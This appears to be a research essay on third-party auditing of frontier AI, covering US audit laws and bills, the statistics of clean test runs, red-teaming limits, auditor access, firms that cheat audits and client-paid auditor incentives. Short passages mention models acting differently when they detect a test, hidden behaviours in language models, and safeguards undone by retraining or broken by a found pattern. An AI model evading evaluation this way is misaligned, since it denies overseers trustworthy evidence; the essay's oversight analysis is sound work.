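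The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluator's independence, access and openness in reporting. Because these conditions mostly cover the terms of the engagement, they help a reader spot an evaluation that the developer controlled or gave too little information, but an incompetent evaluator could meet them. AEF-1 is also voluntary, and some of the organisations it applies to wrote it.

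Governments have begun to publish guidance on evaluation methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. Such guidance could supply the best practices that the Illinois law mentions without naming. It doesn't establish that a particular evaluator follows them.

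### Federal proposals

Members of Congress and one AI company have proposed several federal schemes, none of which is law. The schemes differ on whether evaluators should need a licence and whether they should be private at all.

A House discussion draft in June 2026 proposed licensed private evaluators, called IVOs. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed the IVOs to audit the largest developers. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes audits twice a year and a shield protecting the IVOs from liability. It calls the IVOs "state-licensed", which doesn't match the Examiner's account. The shield might have drawn more firms into the market, but it would also have removed one of the usual penalties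 for careless work.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of auditor. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a licence. The auditor's right of access is clearer than in Illinois because it includes staff and systems.

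A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer keeps its promises. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not hold back a bad report or ask for changes first.

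To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan setting out its methods and its staff's qualifications. Officials would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry as a whole, which is stricter than requiring independence from one client. They would have to revoke the licence if the IVO strayed materially from its plan or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

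Under one ground for revocation, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The auditor's licence would therefore depend partly on whether its verification was right. This rule could be hard to apply, because the bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could argue for years about whether a model meets that test. An IVO could also protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, which would leave the developer and the regulator to work out which ones matter.

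Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now competing proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would license advanced models by requiring federal approval before developers release them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would not depend on the developer for their fees, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

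By contrast, Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026, would not require evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reflected the company's business interests. Anthropic was proposing rules for its own evaluators, so its preference for leaving them unlicensed deserves some suspicion, whatever its motives.

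The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before Illinois requires audits and two years before California's register opens, so developers will choose these auditors without help from either state.

### Would a register mislead people?

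Industry groups that opposed AB 1405 argued that a register without standards would mislead customers, who would take a registration number as a sign of quality. The argument has some merit, because the law requires auditors to print the number on all their advertising, while the statement that it isn't an endorsement appears on a government website that fewer people will read. Even the Transparency Coalition, a supporter whose experts testified on the bills, wrongly wrote that California had created "a state licensing process for IVOs". The state had created a register with no check of auditors' ability and a voluntary designation that does not yet exist.

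American biotechnology has a comparable register. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve clinical trials, must register with the federal health department. The register records that a board exists and how to reach it, but the government does not treat registration as accreditation.

The objection is a weaker argument against having a register than it seems. By the time AB 1405 became law, it included standards of independence and conduct, and the agency may add more. A register is also most useful after something goes wrong. An auditor that signs a worthless report in Illinois can move on to the next developer, whereas California could remove it from the register and so bar it from selling covered audits there. The groups were right that registration reveals little about a new auditor, but that is a reason to state this limit more prominently or to add a test.

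Supporters of the bill replied that a profession has to come before its standards. Accountants and doctors developed most of their standards through practice, and auditors have to do enough AI audits to learn which methods work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and set out the case for making it a profession. The UK government has chosen roughly this order, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as groundwork for certifying individual auditors later.

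This argument also has a gap, because a profession learns from its mistakes only if it finds out about them. A surgeon usually learns whether the patient recovered, but an auditor who wrongly passes a model may never hear of it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. AI auditors could therefore acquire courses, professional codes and credentials without getting better at finding faults.

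California's timetable happens to put standards first, since the criteria for IVOs are due a year before the register opens. But the criteria will apply only to auditors who apply for designation, not to everyone on the register.

### Which rules test the ability to find faults?

| Rule | Competence | Independence | Method | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 | Knowledge of AI; accreditor watches some audits | No consultancy on management systems | Set by the standards | Loss of accreditation |
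| EU notified bodies | Degrees and experience; authority watches some audits | No role in the devices; pay not tied to results | Set by law; authority reviews some files again | Loss of designation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer judges it | No financial interest; pay not tied to results | "Generally accepted" standards | None for the auditor |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor vouches for its own staff | Broad conflict rule; limits on changing jobs | Auditor describes its own | Removal from the register |
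| California SB 813 (voluntary) | State criteria due by 2028 | Free of the client's control; pay not tied to results | State considers the proposed methods | Loss of designation |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs (bill) | Officials review staff qualifications | Independent of the AI industry | Officials must find it adequate | Loss of licence, including for wrongly verified models |

Most of these entries concern auditors' credentials and promises. These are useful because an auditor who knows nothing about AI or owns shares in the client is unlikely to do a good audit. But a highly qualified auditor with no conflicts of interest can still miss a serious fault.

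Proficiency testing of laboratories is the only check described here that directly measures the ability to find faults, because the organiser knows the right answer beforehand. The next most direct check is the second review of a notified body's files, which can expose a missed fault if the evidence is in the file and the second reader is more careful than the first. Observed audits show more about how an auditor works than about how often it misses faults. The FRONTIER Act's rule on wrongly verified models would punish missed faults, but only those that someone else later discovers.

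The state could test AI auditors by giving applicants a system with planted faults and counting how many they find. SB 813 leaves room for such a test, since it defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing risk and lets the Government Operations Agency decide what counts as a demonstration. The agency could require a practical test or accept a list of degrees and past clients, which would be cheaper.

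## What a limited number of tests can prove

Planting faults for an auditor to find can show how often the auditor misses something. But even an auditor who misses nothing sees only part of what a product does, because nobody can ask an AI model every possible question or open every vial a factory fills.

If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for a nerve agent, and can do it again, the model has that flaw, however many earlier requests it refused. But a thousand refusals don't show that the flaw is absent, because the next request might work. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. With some assumptions, though, a run of passes does put an upper limit on how common failures can be.

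### The limit after a clean run

Suppose a product fails in a fraction p of uses, and a tester runs n tests that are independent of each other and typical of ordinary use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

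*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small clinical trials. For more than about 30 tests, the formula gives a result close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports an operation with no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

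After 1,000 clean tests the limit is about 0.3%, so the product could still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance that a product failing once in 1,000 uses passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 | 95% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% |
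| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | less than 0.01% |

The second row uses the size of AdvBench, a popular public set of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) looked at eight public test suites for AI models, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. None was large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% for a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts.

The failure rate may be far below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that a cautious bound can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the test results with other knowledge about the product. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, for example, regulatory guidance tells companies to apply the rule of three to some side effects that appeared only after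 a drug went on sale. The drug's label can then make a very rare side effect look more common than it is.

The 95% confidence level is also a convention. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI controllers in simulation, uses 90%, at which about 45 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the same limit would take 59 runs.

Zero cases may also be an unrealistic expectation when the harm has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who had inhaled methoxyflurane, a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would be 2.4 cases per 1,000. But the investigators expected a few cases even without the drug, so they also followed a similar number of patients who hadn't taken it.

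A single failure shows that a flaw exists, but not how common it is. By Kaur's figures, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times more likely if a model fails on 0.5% of prompts than if it fails on 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even a run with one failure would favour the lower rate, since a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the two rates are instead one in 100,000 and half that, a clean run of the same length is almost equally likely under both, so it is nearly worthless as evidence.

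For very rare harms, the test set needed becomes too large to be practical. Kaur assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 prompts, and calculates that for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a run with no failures would less than double the odds in favour of a model that fails half as often. She doesn't say that any particular weapons risk is that rare, because nobody has good figures. One remedy is to count near misses as well, such as answers that are dangerous but incomplete, because they are more common than complete failures.

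### When 1,000 tests count as 50

Testers often write a modest number of scenarios and then reword each one many times. Suppose 1,000 tests consist of 20 variants of each of 50 scenarios, and all variants of a scenario always give the same result. The 1,000 tests then provide only as much evidence as 50, so the limit is about 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

The variants' results usually agree only partly. Statisticians then divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 variants per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 345 independent tests, and the limit is roughly 0.9%. Kaur considers using the reduced number in the formula a rough approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly.

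In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine 24 faulty statistical models that predict the outcome of a stroke, three times each. It found the fault in 69 of 72 runs. Treating the runs as independent would have given a 95% interval of about 88% to 99% for its success rate. Liu and Yang reported a wider interval, 80% to 99%, because repeated runs on the same model tend to agree.

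Developers often leave out the information a reader would need to make such a correction. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a harmful response from Claude 2. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that its report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among those 1,640. The share of responses that are harmful is the rate that matters to users. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

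*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that each step an AI agent takes depends on the steps before it. A task with 1,000 steps therefore does not count as 1,000 independent tests.

### Do the tests resemble ordinary use?

Tests that find no failures limit the likely failure rate only for the kinds of situations tested. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives rarely include snow. If it snows on one test drive in 10,000, a tester who makes 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of never seeing snow, while a buyer in a snowy region encounters it on nearly every trip. Srivastava proves that if a dangerous system behaves exactly like a safe one except in a rare condition, no analysis of test results that lack that condition can tell the two systems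 apart.

That is a worst case, because a tester who thinks of snow can include it in the tests. The theorem matters more for conditions that nobody thought of and for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

Outside auditors may not know what ordinary use looks like. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that the auditor's sample is biased because only the company has data on its real users, and proposes a way for the two to share data without exposing individuals. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts were at least three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Some difference is to be expected, because most real users aren't trying to do harm. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but she knew of no large public collection of those.

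The tester must also recognise a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a drug is reported to have no serious side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. Software that grades a model's answers can miss failures too. If it detects only half of the harmful answers, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 tests with no detected failures doubles to about 0.6%.

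### Searching for failures

A red-teamer picks the requests most likely to break the system and changes tactics after each refusal, rather than sampling ordinary use. The rule of three's 0.3% limit therefore doesn't apply to 1,000 failed attacks. If the attacks are much harder than anything an ordinary user would try, the failure rate in ordinary use may be far below 0.3%. But a later attacker with a better idea may succeed almost every time. Failed attacks would have given little hint of the single pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards until somebody found it.

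A failed red-team effort shows roughly how much effort an attack takes. If two experts spend three weeks trying to break a model's safeguards and fail, an attacker with similar skills, tools and access will probably need at least that long. This estimate is useful only if the report states the testers' hours, budget, expertise and access. Similarly, if a DNA manufacturer refuses 30 disguised orders for a dangerous virus, its screening can detect those disguises.

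A red team's success rate is hard to interpret because it depends on which attacks the team chose to try. A low rate can also be misleading if attackers can retry. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Success rates are a poor basis for comparing two companies unless the same people attacked both with the same methods and effort.

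Kaur suggests treating a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and asking how often it would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. Ordinary prompts would provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000 only after about 4,400 prompts without a failure. If the campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, perhaps because it counts trivial slips as successes, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

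These percentages are illustrative. A red team can estimate the real value of the first by attacking a model it knows to be unsafe, much as a laboratory tests its method on a sample with known contamination. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the red team succeeded against them. The second is harder to estimate because someone has to decide which models are acceptable.

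### When the product changes after the test

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that an AI agent's failure rates have to be measured again if the developer updates the model behind it. A vaccine maker that changes a supplier may similarly need new evidence that its product is still the same. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and they want findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. They would keep periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and use automated monitoring for things that change weekly.

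A dishonest company could pass an audit with one model and then sell another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair the new model could be if it has to agree with the old one only on the cases the auditor checked. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 5,000 in each of two groups, and approves half of each group. An auditor checks 1,000 decisions, chosen in the best possible way. By their formula, the lender could still switch to a model whose approval rates for the two groups differ by 80 percentage points. This assumes the lender can build a model that produces any pattern of decisions. In their experiments with real types of model, the gaps were smaller, and larger audits reduced them but did not eliminate them.

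### What a certificate adds

Passing an audit may only slightly raise the probability that a company complies. Suppose 800 of 1,000 companies comply, and an auditor passes 95% of the compliant companies (760) and 50% of the others (100). Of the 860 companies that pass, 760 comply, or about 88%. Passing therefore raises the probability of compliance from 80% to about 88%, which is a small gain for an audit that may be expensive.

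A stricter auditor who passes only 10% of the 200 non-compliant companies would give 20 false passes, and about 97% of certified companies would comply. Passing more of the compliant companies makes much less difference. If the lenient auditor passed all 800 of them, the figure would rise only to 89%. If an auditor passed every company, the share of certified companies that comply would stay at 80%, the same as before the audit.

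How likely a passing company is to be compliant also depends on how many companies in its industry comply. If only 20% do, a company that passes the lenient auditor has a 32% chance of being compliant, and one that passes the strict auditor has a 70% chance. Certificates are therefore less reliable in industries where few companies comply, which is where customers need them most.

The same arithmetic makes alarms about very rare faults unreliable. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of the people it flags have the condition. An auditor who screens thousands of employees for a saboteur, or millions of DNA orders for a terrorist, should expect mostly false alarms and needs a second, more careful check.

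In practice nobody can do this calculation for most AI audits, because hardly anyone has measured how often the auditors give a false pass.

### What more access would reveal

Casper and colleagues were the first to argue in full that testers need more than black-box access. A tester who can only send queries can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from the filters around it. The tester also can't use gradients, which make the search for attacks much more efficient by showing how to change an input to push the model towards a forbidden answer. The tester can't retrain the model either, even though several studies have found that retraining on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety measures.

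White-box access, meaning full access to a model's weights and internal activity, permits all of this. It might also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. A tester limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. If a classifier couldn't detect from the model's internal activity whether a user had just claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics. They admit that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

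The term "outside-the-box access" refers to access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with staff. For a compliance audit, these sources are often more useful than the model itself, because querying the model cannot show whether the company ran the tests it promised or whether a manager overruled a warning.

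A drug sterility test uses up the vials tested, so a laboratory tests only a few from each batch. If 1% of the vials are contaminated, a sample of 20 will miss the contamination 82% of the time. Inspectors therefore also read the batch records and watch the filling line.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to examine it. Its lowest access level combines queries with minimal information, and its highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

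An evaluator with more access could also leak a way around a model's safeguards, or pass the developer's trade secrets to another client that competes with it. A developer could reduce these risks by letting evaluators run tests through an interface on its own servers or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, but both methods take up staff time.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit needs at least black-box testing, which provides evidence about the system itself rather than about documents, works for any design, and is easy to repeat. The paper's further claim that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong. They match only if the company gives the auditor the same product it sells and that product responds to the auditor as it does to other users.

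The evidence that white-box access helps is mixed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent with different tools for finding hidden behaviours in language models. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best black-box tool, while the white-box tools helped only on some models. Liu and Yang found that letting an AI auditor see the weights of two small neural networks barely improved its description of them. Audit reports can also cite internal evidence without really using it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), reports cited about ten pieces of evidence each when white-box material was available, and almost as many when the researchers had shuffled that material.

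These results weaken the claim that seeing inside a model makes an audit better, at least with today's tools and AI auditors. They don't affect the case for access to records and interviews, and the auditor couldn't retrain the model in either of the first two experiments. Developers who cite these results as a reason to let auditors only query a model would be overstating what they show.

### Companies that cheat on the test

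A company that can recognise an auditor's queries can answer them differently from everyone else's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads the regulators would have found.

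A company may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends a lending model 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point over the permitted limit. Each altered decision moves one group's rate by half a point, so the company has to change only two. To detect this, the auditor can include some applications for which they already know the model's real decision, perhaps from earlier use of the public service. But by the formula Godinot and colleagues give, 20 such applications would expose the two changes only about 10% of the time, even if the company couldn't tell which applications the auditor already had answers for.

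A company can cheat an audit more easily if it knows what the auditor knows or will check. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, proved that a company that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose some that look both fair and honest. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is therefore easy to fool, while one with private data has a better chance of detecting false answers. Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of queries, then using cryptography to let the auditor read some of the answers without the company learning which. The company would have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, and the auditor would be more likely to catch a false one.

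Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The highest requires an audit that can rule out significant deception by the company, and they say that nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

All these defences assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that a cryptographic proof can confirm that an auditor did the calculation correctly, but not that the numbers came from the real model. An auditor who wanted to help the company could make up the numbers.

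## What happens when the client pays the auditor

An auditor who gives a client a failing report may lose that client's business. The temptation to be lenient depends on the fees at stake, the chance that someone exposes a false report, and the penalty the auditor would then face.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor expects $500,000 in future fees from a client, and an honest bad report would create a 50% chance of losing them. Honesty then costs the auditor $250,000 on average. A false pass would cost the auditor $5 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business if it were discovered. If the chance of discovery is 2%, a false pass costs only $100,000 on average, so a purely self-interested auditor would issue one. Such an auditor would report honestly only if the chance of discovery were above 5%, the point at which a false pass also costs $250,000 on average.

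An auditor that lost a client would lose only the profit on the client's fees, and in a competitive market that profit might be small. DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and a companion paper explain why there is some profit to lose. The first year with a new client is expensive because the auditor's staff are still learning how the company works. Rival firms therefore bid below cost to win the client and expect to recover the money in later years. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers it, which gives the client leverage over the auditor.

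DeAngelo argued that large audit firms can resist this pressure better because a firm caught cheating for one client may lose all its others. If each client is worth $500,000 and cheating has a 5% chance of being discovered, a firm with 20 clients risks $9.5 million of other business, an expected loss of $475,000. A firm with two clients risks $500,000, an expected loss of $25,000. Only the large firm's expected loss from cheating is more than the $250,000 it would lose by being honest.

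Simunic and Stein (1986) criticised this argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. They pointed out that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and they found the link between an audit firm's size and its ability to discover errors very vague. DeAngelo had defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it, and the fear of losing other clients mainly affects the reporting.

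Auditors of frontier AI can't easily reduce their dependence on each client by taking on many, because there are only a few frontier developers, and losing any one of them would probably hurt the auditor financially.

### Shopping for a pass

Even scrupulous auditors make mistakes, so a company that keeps trying new ones can eventually get a bad product passed. If each auditor wrongly passes a bad product 20% of the time, a company that tries four has about a 59% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^4). This assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently. If they all use the same test questions, later attempts add little to the chance of a pass.

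Shopping for an auditor misleads readers because the company can hide the failed audits. Suppose half of all products are good, and each auditor passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If a company tries one auditor and gets a pass, its product is 83% likely to be good. If the company was willing to try up to four auditors and publishes only a pass, the probability drops to 63%. A reader who learned that one auditor had passed the product and three had failed it would conclude that it was almost certainly bad.

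Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to default, face both problems, since the company selling the bond usually pays for the rating. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled them in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, the seller sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. The agency therefore earns nothing from a bad rating. An agency whose own analysis indicates a bad investment will publish a good rating anyway if

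fee > e × p × R

where e is the probability that its analysis is right, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and R is the value of its reputation. The agency gets caught only if the investment really is bad and then defaults. With e at 80%, p at 25% and a reputation worth $5 million, the expected cost of lying is $1 million, and the agency will lie for any higher fee.

Some investors in the model see through inflated ratings and others take them at face value. A seller will pay more for a good rating when more investors are trusting. Ratings inflation is therefore worst in a boom, when trust is high and few investments default. A second agency gives investors more information, but it also gives the seller another chance at a good rating, and for a broad range of assumptions the market works worse with two agencies than with one. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that the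 quality of corporate bond ratings declined as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor.

In 2008, New York's attorney general negotiated a reform with the three main credit rating agencies under which sellers pay upfront, regardless of the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but sellers can still shop around and publish only the best one. Preventing that requires automatic disclosure of every rating a seller requests. Even then, a seller could sound out agencies informally before requesting a rating.

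AI companies have the same opportunity. Several of the new laws and bills require a fee that doesn't depend on the result, but that is only the first half of this remedy. California's AB 1405 lets the audited company keep the report to itself, so it could commission several audits and show its customers the best one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors' pay comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

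Auditors needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

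The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool instead of letting the plant pay, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
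- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the plants.

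| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average amount by which auditors understated pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

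Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The reform is therefore unlikely to have merely attracted more honest firms. Because these auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, the result also counts against some psychologists' idea that auditors who work closely with clients can't help being biased.

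The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was not statistically significant, nor was the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limit. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. It ordered closure or cut off utilities, or threatened to, in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants just over the limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants at more than ten times the limit.

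The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Some of the changes probably work only in combination. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business no matter who paid the fee. Without back-checks, auditors could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or take a bribe from the plant as well.

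The accuracy bonus may have made auditors report more accurately. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But at about that time the researchers also showed auditors how their first-year readings scored, and more audit firms joined the scheme, so the bonus may not explain all of the jump. In the old system, audit firms that the engineers had recently back-checked also reported more accurately, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own.

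The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can fail badly and that a reform can largely fix it. People sometimes also cite it as proof that auditors shouldn't take money from the companies they audit, which it doesn't establish. The reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the work, and the payer may have been the least important of these. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

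### Factory auditors and vehicle testers

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, compared auditors without an experiment, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when the team had visited that supplier before.

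Both patterns fit the theory, but they also have innocent explanations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a supplier may have fixed its problems after the first visit. Without back-checks, nobody knows how many violations there actually were. Less experienced and less trained teams also recorded fewer violations, as did all-male teams. There is no obvious reason why these teams would mostly visit better factories, so the number of violations recorded probably depends partly on who the auditors are.

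In many American states, cars must pass an emissions test, and owners can choose which facility tests them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Owners have little use for an accurate reading, so leniency is one of the few things a facility can offer them when it can't compete freely on price.

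Another study makes less convincing the explanation that areas with many test stations simply have cleaner cars. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. Some owners may have repaired their cars in time, but so many are unlikely to have done so at once.

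### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that auditors depend on their reputation for business. Their best example is company accounts. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) report in *The State of Audit Quality* that serious misstatements in the accounts of US public companies, all of which pay their own auditors, have been relatively rare since 2007, at a rate well below the 5% that auditors commonly treat as acceptable risk. Of 20 audit committee members interviewed, 19 said audit quality in the market was strong.

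The committee members help choose the auditors, so their praise is weak evidence. The misstatement figures are better evidence, but they include only errors that someone later discovered and corrected. They also can't separate the effect of reputation from the effect of regulation. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an oversight board has decided who may audit American public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors.

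An auditor's reputation sometimes has market value. Simunic and Stein note that companies often switch to a well-known audit firm when they first sell shares to the public, presumably because investors trust the name. But they reviewed mixed evidence on whether the big firms could charge more for their reputation. A study of 397 American audits found no premium, while a study of 136 Australian companies found one.

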